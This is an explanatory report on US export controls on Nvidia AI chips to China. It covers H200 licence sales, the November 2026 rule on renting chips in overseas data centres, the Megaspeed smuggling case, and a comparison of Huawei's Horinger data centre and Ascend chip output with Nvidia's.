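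There was also little money at stake. The $2.4 billion was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the quarter, and Beijing's limits made a much larger sum unlikely.

The halt is a company's decision, so it did not by itself cancel the licences. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips that reached the city under licence should not need further American approval to enter the mainland. If Chinese companies already own some of the stockpile, Beijing could still let those chips in.

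Congress has continued to investigate. The committee said four approved buyers (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD) are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Their listings appear to conflict with a policy that excludes military users, but the list is separate from the BIS rules, and the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. From 1 to 3 December the committee held private interviews about H200 and H20 shipments. Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, said Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, would face more questions in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026).

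### The case for selling

Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. Nvidia's case rests largely on software. Developers write AI programs with Nvidia's CUDA tools, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes time and skill. Nvidia argues that if Chinese developers can't buy its chips, they will do that work, and every bug they fix will make the Chinese alternative more attractive to the next customer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the same argument in July 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

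This argument holds only if the Chinese government lets its companies stay dependent on American chips, and it did not do so with the H20 and then the H200. It kept American chips out of most inference, which is probably the larger market, and allowed a limited number for training, where it had no good substitute. Beijing kept trying to replace Nvidia even after the US permitted sales.

Washington's changes of policy may be partly to blame. Between April and December 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 to China, allowed them again and then permitted sales of the much better H200. No government would want its main industries to rely on a supplier whose permission to sell could be revoked by letter. A steady policy of selling might have kept more Chinese companies on Nvidia's software, but the US has not tried one since 2022.

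Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. The price of an H200 server tripled in a year. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export limits, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The price rise and the orders are strong signs of dependence, but the controls caused much of the scarcity behind them. Neither shows that selling more H200s would have made the dependence last.

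Nvidia and its supporters also argue that Chinese sales pay for American research. Kress said in 2025 that every licensed sale would benefit the US economy, which must be true in the narrow sense that the company earns a profit and the government collects a tariff. But a lack of Chinese revenue was not holding back Nvidia's research. In the latest quarter, the company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, while its entire operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion.

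The revenue could have been larger in an open market. McGuire notes that Nvidia got 20–25% of its revenue from China before the controls, and a fifth of its current data-centre revenue would be more than $21 billion a quarter. Much of that would have replaced other sales, because Nvidia cannot get enough factory capacity and memory to meet demand. Blackwell chips use a refined version of the TSMC process used for the H200 and need the same kind of memory.

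### What three million H200s would have added

In arguing against the sales, McGuire first supposed that Nvidia would send China three million H200s in 2026, about 9% of the computing power he expected the company to produce that year. By his calculation, those chips would give China more AI compute than its own factories could supply in any one year until at least 2028 or 2029.

McGuire's most generous forecast puts the 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, at two million chips. The best of them has 80% of an H200's total processing performance, so all two million equal at most 1.6 million H200s. Adding three million H200s would have nearly tripled China's new supply that year.

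Three million H200s are also equivalent to two campuses the size of Colossus 2. McGuire imagined four Chinese companies each putting 750,000 of the chips in one data centre. Each of those sites would have been about three times as powerful as the largest data centre in the world when he wrote, but by late November 2026 it would have ranked behind Colossus 2, Abilene and New Carlisle. This does little to weaken his argument, because he had expected larger American sites to follow.

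The January rule, written after McGuire's analysis, made exports of three million H200s to China very unlikely. Under the 50% condition, Nvidia would have needed to ship six million to American customers. McGuire's production figures imply that Nvidia made at most 3.2 million Hopper chips of all kinds in 2024 and 2025. Even if all of them had been H200s for American customers, the limit would have been 1.6 million, unless Nvidia made many more in 2026.

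He was right about demand, since companies asked to export 3.4 million chips. But he misjudged Beijing, thinking its refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to win access to better chips. When better chips became available, China restricted those too. At most about 110,000 appear to have been sold, less than 4% of the number in his calculation.

That outcome is weak evidence that the licences were safe. BIS had approved 579,868 H200s, more than a third of what Huawei could produce in 2026 by the highest forecast, and US rules would not have stopped most of them from entering China. Tencent's licences alone cover 150,000 chips. If all were H200s, Tencent could use them to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about seven weeks.

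The graphics cards may add more compute than the H200s did. A card needs no licence if it is not designed or marketed for data centres and its TPP is below 4,800. Three million cards just under that limit would have a combined TPP of about 14.4 billion, equal to about 900,000 H200s. The true figure could be much lower, and the orders may not all be delivered. The cards are also poorly suited to training large models, because they lack the H200's fast links and high-bandwidth memory. But Chinese companies could use them for inference and keep their few H200s for training.

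## The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

Nvidia appears to have sold Chinese companies at most about 110,000 licensed H200s, but those companies could also rent American chips in other countries. US export controls used to allow a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore to buy Nvidia's best chips and let a Chinese developer use them over a network. The United States began to restrict this on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more compute than about 760 H100s can supply. They also need a licence to ship such chips to most customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk of smuggling.

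### Renting a chip was not exporting it

Export controls apply when goods, software or technology leave a country or change hands abroad. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that computing capacity supplied over a network fell outside its rules. It confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS wrote both opinions years before it first controlled AI chips.

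A Malaysian company could therefore buy 10,000 H100s, install them in the state of Johor and rent all of them to a developer in Beijing. The developer could then upload its data, train a model and download the result without any chip entering China.

Buying chips through a foreign subsidiary was legally riskier than renting them. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies even if the subsidiary receiving the chips is in Singapore. A Chinese company that rented chips from an independent operator avoided this requirement.

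### A year of confusion about subsidiaries

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have created a worldwide licensing system that gave close allies nearly unrestricted access to chips and limited how many most other countries could buy. It also added a control on the weights, or parameters, of some advanced models whose developers keep them private. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

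However, BIS did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule, which had moved parts of the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned companies to a new section of the regulations. An exporter could easily conclude that BIS had stopped enforcing the 2023 requirement too.

On 31 May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on the limits of its 2025 enforcement pause. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, a law firm's note to clients, says the 2025 announcement suspended only the new country-based requirements. Exporters still had to find out where a customer was and who ultimately owned it. Until further notice, BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had. It also pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig reads as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

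The guidance covered sales to Chinese-owned companies. It did not stop an operator with no Chinese owner from buying chips and renting them to Chinese customers.

### How much compute Chinese companies use abroad

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that China could have remote access to about one million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). BIS gave no figure. The table compares the think tank's estimates with others from late 2026, counting each H200 as one H100-equivalent.

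| | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s that Nvidia sold to Chinese companies | at most 110,000 | n/a |
| Chinese remote access, end of 2026 | 1.0 million | 0.68–1.46 million |
| Colossus 2, late November 2026 | 1.475 million | n/a |
| Chinese remote access, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 1.97–3.91 million |

Even the low estimate for 2026 is six times the number of H200s sold, so the rules on renting probably matter more than the H200 licences did. But the rented chips are spread over many data centres and customers. Unlike the chips at Colossus 2, one million H100-equivalents in several countries cannot easily work together on a single training run.

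Industry evidence also suggests that Chinese demand is large. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Mustaffa (2026) quotes a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project who says operators may have reserved half of their contracted electricity for Chinese clients. He is a single anonymous source, and reserving power does not mean that chips have been installed.

### What the rule requires

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

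The rule regulates the supply of chips to a data centre, so BIS did not have to declare that renting is itself an export. A company needs a licence to export a chip, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

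- Compute is significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the same measure that helps decide which chips need an export licence.
- The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Data centres are linked if their owner networks them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.
- The rule also covers a later change of use. An operator that bought chips to serve Malaysian banks may need a licence if it switches them to Chinese customers.
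- US rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. This rule has no such exemption, so a supplier cannot avoid it by building the chips into a server abroad.
- Data centres that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions".

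The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A Chinese company could presumably keep using rented chips to choose which videos people see, but would need to separate that work from training a chatbot.

### How small the threshold is

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 758 chips. The H200 has the same limit. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so its limit is 333 chips, which would fit in five standard racks.

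A cluster of 758 H100s draws about one megawatt, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. Colossus 2 has almost 2,000 times as much compute. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 26 years on the smaller cluster, even with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. In 145 days, the cluster could perform about 7.5×10²⁴ operations, or 1.5% of what Grok 4 needed, which is enough to train a useful but much smaller model.

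A Chinese developer might try to avoid the limit by renting a little compute in many places. To use one million H100-equivalents that way, it would need more than 1,300 separate data centres, and Malaysia has only 117. If the operator linked them to train one model, their compute would count together. Inference is easier to divide, since a single site can handle each request. But an operator that balances requests between sites would probably be linking them too.

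The rule is therefore well designed to stop large training runs, if suppliers know who is renting the chips. The low limit also applies to companies far from the frontier. Morrison Foerster expects disagreement over the limit and how operators must add up compute, and suggests that companies comment on both.

### Licences for five more countries

The second part of the rule applies even when no Chinese company is involved. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means sending goods to a buyer, or for a use, that the licence or law does not allow.

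Customers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. Amazon could therefore send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one. The exemption does not appear to extend to remote access, so Amazon would still need a licence to provide significant compute there to Chinese companies.

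The new rule is narrower than the Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for most of the world. It formally repeals most of that system, including its control on model weights. It keeps BIS's worldwide authority over foreign-made chips, including those that TSMC ships directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

BIS also tightened its checks on chip factories. A factory or packaging company has to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, unless it can show otherwise. It has fewer ways to show otherwise for some designers, depending on their location or parent company. These checks are meant to stop a different kind of evasion, in which a Chinese designer has its own chips made abroad.

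### What is known about Megaspeed

The largest public investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power for training AI models. Megaspeed began as part of a Chinese gaming company and became Southeast Asia's biggest buyer of Nvidia chips. Bloomberg calculated that its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). At $37,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $4.6 billion would buy about 120,000 H200s.

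Those purchases do not prove that Megaspeed broke the law. Before November 2026 an independent company could generally buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia and rent them to Chinese customers. Megaspeed would have broken US rules if it shipped the chips to China without a licence, or if it bought them on behalf of a Chinese-owned company that needed one.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the next month. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that American and Singaporean officials then inspected a site and interviewed the company's chief executive. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce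 later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request. It found no reported charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed as of 11 November. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company anything covered by US export rules, and officials refuse applications by default. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not find that any took place.

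Prosecutors have since alleged that Megaspeed and its Chinese customers obtained restricted Nvidia technology through an elaborate scheme to evade the controls, according to *DOJ Targets Alleged NVIDIA Chip Pipeline to China Involving Megaspeed* (Chastain, 2026), published on 8 December. Megaspeed had earlier denied wrongdoing and hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance.

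### Other evidence of smuggling

Courts have confirmed some smaller cases. A Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling offences. Prosecutors said the company and its owner had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, which would provide less than 1% of the compute that Chinese companies may be able to use remotely.

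Total smuggling is probably much larger, though estimates are very uncertain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Some servers do reach the unofficial market in mainland China, but the price of an H200 server there tripled in a year, so smugglers were not bringing in nearly enough to meet demand.

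Smuggling and renting are partly substitutes. If the new rule makes it hard to rent chips in Malaysia, Chinese developers will have more reason to pay smugglers. They may get less for their money, since it is harder to get spare parts and technical support for a few thousand smuggled chips than for a rented data centre.

### What a cloud operator can know

A data-centre operator can easily measure how much compute a customer uses, because it bills customers for the chips they rent. At the $11.50 per chip-hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX, renting 333 chips for a year costs about $34 million. An operator is unlikely to have many customers that large, so it can investigate each one.

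Finding out who controls the customer is harder. A Chinese developer can rent through a foreign reseller or a newly formed company whose records list only a local director. The rule directs operators and exporters to look for direct and indirect ownership, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Under US export law, a company can also have "knowledge" of something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, or deliberately avoids finding out. That makes it risky to accept a suspicious customer without checking, but a careful operator can still miss a well-hidden owner.

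Several companies might also get round the limit by splitting an order, with each renting 200 H100s and claiming to be independent. The operator would have to discover that four of them had Chinese parents to know that their combined use was above 758 H100s.

BIS has few people to do such checks itself. In 2025 it had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, which contains four of the five newly restricted countries. It can also be slow to act, even against a very large buyer such as Megaspeed. The Megaspeed investigation began more than a year before the end of 2025, but BIS did not add the company to the Entity List until November 2026. Senator Maria Cantwell has criticised the Commerce Department's handling of the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). The Justice Department had asked Commerce to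 pause, which may explain part of the delay.

The threat of losing future supplies may work better than inspections, because operators need newer chips every few years to stay competitive. A data centre that refuses to comply in February 2027 may keep its Chinese customers for a while, but its chips will become outdated. The threat is weakest for an operator that has already bought all the chips it needs for the next few years.

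### Objections from industry and host countries

BIS put the rule into force without asking for comments beforehand, but will accept them until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster says parts of the rule surprised companies and will have major effects on several industries. It also says BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legality of earlier data-centre deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have good reason to object if BIS tried to punish it now for providing that access.

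The countries that host the data centres have more to lose. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of all the investment it approved. On 13 November, before BIS released the rule, bankers said that lenders had halted about half of their financing deals for new data centres there, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). The investigations and the prospect of new controls had therefore already deterred lenders.

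Malaysia has mostly cooperated. Its trade minister told operators to comply with the rule, and the government told them not to host or serve the seven listed companies. It is also considering a law to monitor data centres and the chips they use, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could help more than extra American inspectors, because Malaysian officials can enter the buildings and demand local companies' records.

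But Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December that Malaysia would not agree to stop Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. He said it would accept US conditions on where American companies may export chips they produce in Malaysia (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). His remarks were about chip production and did not settle whether Malaysian data centres may serve Chinese customers. Malaysia had asked Washington to clarify how the rule applies to such services.

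The United States can put pressure on host countries. The rule includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements, Stan reports. These would be costly for Malaysia, since the United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, investing about RM60 billion compared with China's RM38 billion. But a threat of tariffs may also persuade host countries to buy Chinese chips, whose supply the US government cannot cut off as easily.

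### Beijing's choices

The Chinese government could respond to the rule without retaliating, by letting in some of the H200s reported to be in Hong Kong or by directing more of its companies' spending to Chinese chips. Its earlier decision to restrict H200 imports was easier because Chinese developers could rent better chips in Southeast Asia. If the November rule works, keeping American chips out of China will hurt those developers more.

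Under the rule, a Chinese company would need a US licence to move the H200s from Hong Kong to its own subsidiary in Southeast Asia. An independent operator there would need a licence to receive them if it planned to provide significant compute to Chinese customers. BIS could grant those licences, but if it refused and Beijing kept its import limits, many of the chips would stay idle in Hong Kong.

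## Huawei's Horinger data centre: Chinese chips and ample power

The Chinese chip designer Huawei has built an AI data centre at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, using its own Ascend chips. In November 2026 the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute on 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It is one of the largest AI data centres in China but has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. The site is limited by a shortage of chips rather than electricity, because export controls restrict Huawei's access to the machines and memory it needs to make them.

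### What satellite images show at Horinger

Contractors began clearing land for the campus in October 2023. It has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) leaves out the north zone because its roofs have too few cooling towers for AI servers. In the other two zones it counts four finished AI buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

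Three of the four appear to be running. Some of their cooling fans left coloured traces in a satellite image, which happens when the blades spin while the camera records one colour after another. Epoch AI expects the fourth to start in late December 2026 and a fifth in early 2028.

| Date | AI buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
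| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The table gives 216 MW for four buildings, not 286 MW, because Epoch AI assumes only 76% of the racks are in use. That is the reported average for the whole Horinger New Area, and Huawei's buildings could be fuller. The three running buildings would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents if every rack were in use.

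Huawei has not disclosed how many chips the data centre holds. Cottier and Bye infer the types from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened, and estimate that the site has 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C can perform 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for an H100, so it counts as 0.76 of an H100. Their 90% confidence interval for the site's compute is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3–13% of the June figure for Colossus 2.

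Real performance may be lower. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C does 60% as much work as an H100, which would reduce Horinger's total to about 65,000.

Even so, the site's chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months, at 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers. Colossus 2, as it stood in June, would need about a week with 8-bit numbers.

Of the Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed in depth, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger in size: Huawei's own campus at Wuhu and a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, owned by the data-centre company VNET. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres that Epoch AI was tracking in July.

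Outside analysts may have missed some Chinese data centres. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) describes a visit for the state-run Global Times to the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI cards in a hall of only about 2,000 square metres. If its cards were as fast as the 910C, it would have about as much compute as Horinger. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reports that Envision, a Chinese energy company, has finished what it calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility.

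The 7% figure compares Horinger with Colossus 2 in June. Horinger's computing capacity is 5.5% of Epoch AI's late-November estimate for Colossus 2, which is 1.475 million H100-equivalents.

### Compute per megawatt

Horinger has about 476 H100-equivalents for each megawatt of IT power (81,000 ÷ 170). Colossus 2 had about 1,175 in June (1,112,000 ÷ 946), or 2.5 times as many. The table adds three other sites, using figures from Epoch AI sources including *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*.

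| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (June 2026) | Nvidia Blackwell | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 557 |
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 189 |

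VNET's site and Horinger use mostly the same chip, so the 17% difference between their ratios gives an idea of how rough these ratios are. The gap between Ascend and Blackwell is much larger and roughly matches the chips' specifications. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list the 910C as performing about half as many operations per joule as Nvidia's B200.

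Alibaba's site comes last because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But by the same estimates, its roughly 214,000 H20s can together read about 2.5 times as much data from memory per second as Horinger's Ascends, so the site could be better for inference.

Colossus 2 had 13.7 times as much compute as Horinger in June. It had about 440,000 chips, 3.9 times as many, and each was on average 3.5 times as fast as Horinger's. The gap is therefore due about equally to the number of chips and their speed.

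The site's power capacity matters more than the type of chip it uses. If Huawei could put Blackwell chips in Horinger's 170 MW, the site would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents, only 18% of the June figure for Colossus 2. If it could run 946 MW of Ascend chips, roughly 630,000 of them, it would have about 450,000 H100-equivalents, or 40% of that figure.

Horinger's computing power per megawatt will probably fall. Epoch AI expects the fifth building to add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or 274 per megawatt, because it will use the newer Ascend 950. Part of the drop comes from how Epoch AI rates the chips. The 910C has no built-in 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI rates it by its 16-bit speed, but it rates the 950 by its 8-bit speed, which is half that of an H100. For a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers, the 950 is faster than the 910C.

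### Why Huawei can't simply make more chips

To match the June compute of Colossus 2, Huawei would need about 1.55 million chips like those at Horinger. In a September 2026 report on Huawei's roadmap, Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million Ascends of all types in 2026. Because many are weaker than the 910C, they add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the estimate.

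Lithography, the printing of circuits on silicon, is one of the causes. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that export controls keep out of China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes processors for Huawei, uses older machines whose light has a longer wavelength, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes. This takes longer, costs more and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, the successor to Blackwell.

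SMIC also discards more of the chips it makes. Blablová and Rahman cite yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) below 50% for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, compared with 90% for TSMC's.

Yield falls exponentially as chips get larger, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same density of defects, the yield for an AI processor of 800 square millimetres would be 0.7 raised to the power of 800/137, or about 12%.

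This probably explains why Huawei made the Ascend 950's dies smaller than those of its predecessor, the 910C. The 910C contains two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950's are about 400. In the same example, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18% to 35% and fit more dies on each wafer.

SMIC can't respond quickly to new orders either. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites JP Morgan's estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from the start of wafer production to a packaged chip. It also reports plans to increase China's 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month.

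More processors won't help much until Huawei can get more HBM, which Epoch AI considers the tightest limit on its output. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, before the United States restricted its sale to China. Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, has only begun to make HBM in quantity. Huawei's estimated production for 2026 depends on where it gets memory for each type of chip:

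| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The figures for smuggling are speculative, because Epoch AI bases them on unexplained increases in two distributors' revenue.

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt, because that stage needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth. It reserves the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to generating the answer.

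The chips at Horinger are not fully Chinese. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, another Chinese company, in breach of US controls. Horinger is therefore better evidence of what Huawei could assemble from foreign parts than of what China can now make by itself.

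### Projections to 2031

Epoch AI also estimates how many Ascends Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, once the foreign stockpile is gone. It expects CXMT to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. The table shows Nvidia's resulting advantage over Huawei.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
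| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth produced | 71 times | 32 times |

Total compute is the product of the first two rows. The ratio of 200 for 2026 leaves out chips with foreign or slower memory, so it is much larger than the ratio of about 25 for Huawei's actual output.

China therefore solves much of its memory problem by 2028 but still falls far behind, because Nvidia will be selling much faster processors while Huawei will still be using a 5–7 nanometre-class process. In 2028 Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. If it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's.

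The 2028 figures depend on Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra chip, which the company has not finished designing. Reports of the chip's memory range from 192 gigabytes to one terabyte, and Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. More memory on each chip would reduce Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte and the number of chips it could make from the same memory supply.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is rougher and deliberately optimistic. If China began processing two million memory wafers a month and used 30% of them for HBM, Huawei might produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in a year. That is 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, and about as much AI compute as the world had in operation at the end of 2025. China could therefore have a great deal of compute even if controls kept it far behind.

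After 2030, Huawei plans to use a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor circuits on top of another. By 2031 it aims to fit as many transistors over each square millimetre as a 1.4-nanometre process would, though the chips would be less efficient and more expensive. Huawei is trying the technique first on phone processors, which are small and run cool. Stacking two large AI dies would worsen the yield problem, because both would have to work. If only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies worked, and Huawei stacked them without testing them, about 1.4% of the pairs would work.

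Huawei's first stacked Ascend chip is due in 2030, while Nvidia's Feynman chips should use stacked 1.6-nanometre circuits in 2028. Somala and Bye (2026) write in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei may move faster than these dates suggest, since it presented an accelerated roadmap in September 2026. They still think it is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

### Can cheap electricity make up for inefficient chips?

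China generated about 10,000 TWh of electricity in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. It added more than 400 GW of generating capacity that year, mostly solar and wind, while the United States added about 50 GW. China's electricity use grew by around 600 TWh in 2024, nearly as much as Berkeley Lab expects all US data centres to consume in 2030.

Some Chinese commentators expect electricity to decide the AI race. Li calls it Washington's "shortest stave", after the proverb that a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue more mildly that China's power boom could help it narrow the gap.

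Cheap power can nearly offset the cost of the extra electricity that Ascends use. Horinger needs 2.5 times as much energy as Colossus 2 for the same arithmetic, so its electricity would have to cost 40% as much per MWh for the bills to match. To match a US data centre that paid $116.53 per MWh, PJM's average wholesale cost for early 2026, Horinger would need to pay $47. Industrial customers in Inner Mongolia paid roughly $50–60 in 2025. But to match a US campus that pays $60, Horinger would need to pay $24.

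But electricity costs much less than the chips. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at about $40,000 and assumes $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT. On 4-bit arithmetic, which is common in inference, one B300 does the work of 6.75 of Huawei's chips. Those would cost $135,000, or $95,000 more than the B300. At Colossus 2 each chip uses about 2.15 kilowatts of IT power, including its share of the servers, so five years of electricity at PJM's price would cost about $11,000 per chip. Free electricity would save Huawei's customer only a small part of the extra $95,000.

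The calculation is different for work that depends on memory bandwidth. Two 950DTs cost as much as one B300 and can read as much data from memory per second. By Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger's fifth building, the pair would use about 65% more power than the B300, so Chinese electricity would need to be about 40% cheaper to offset the difference, which is possible. Huawei's software does not yet use Ascends as well as Nvidia's software uses its chips, but if it did, cheap power could make Ascends competitive for some inference.

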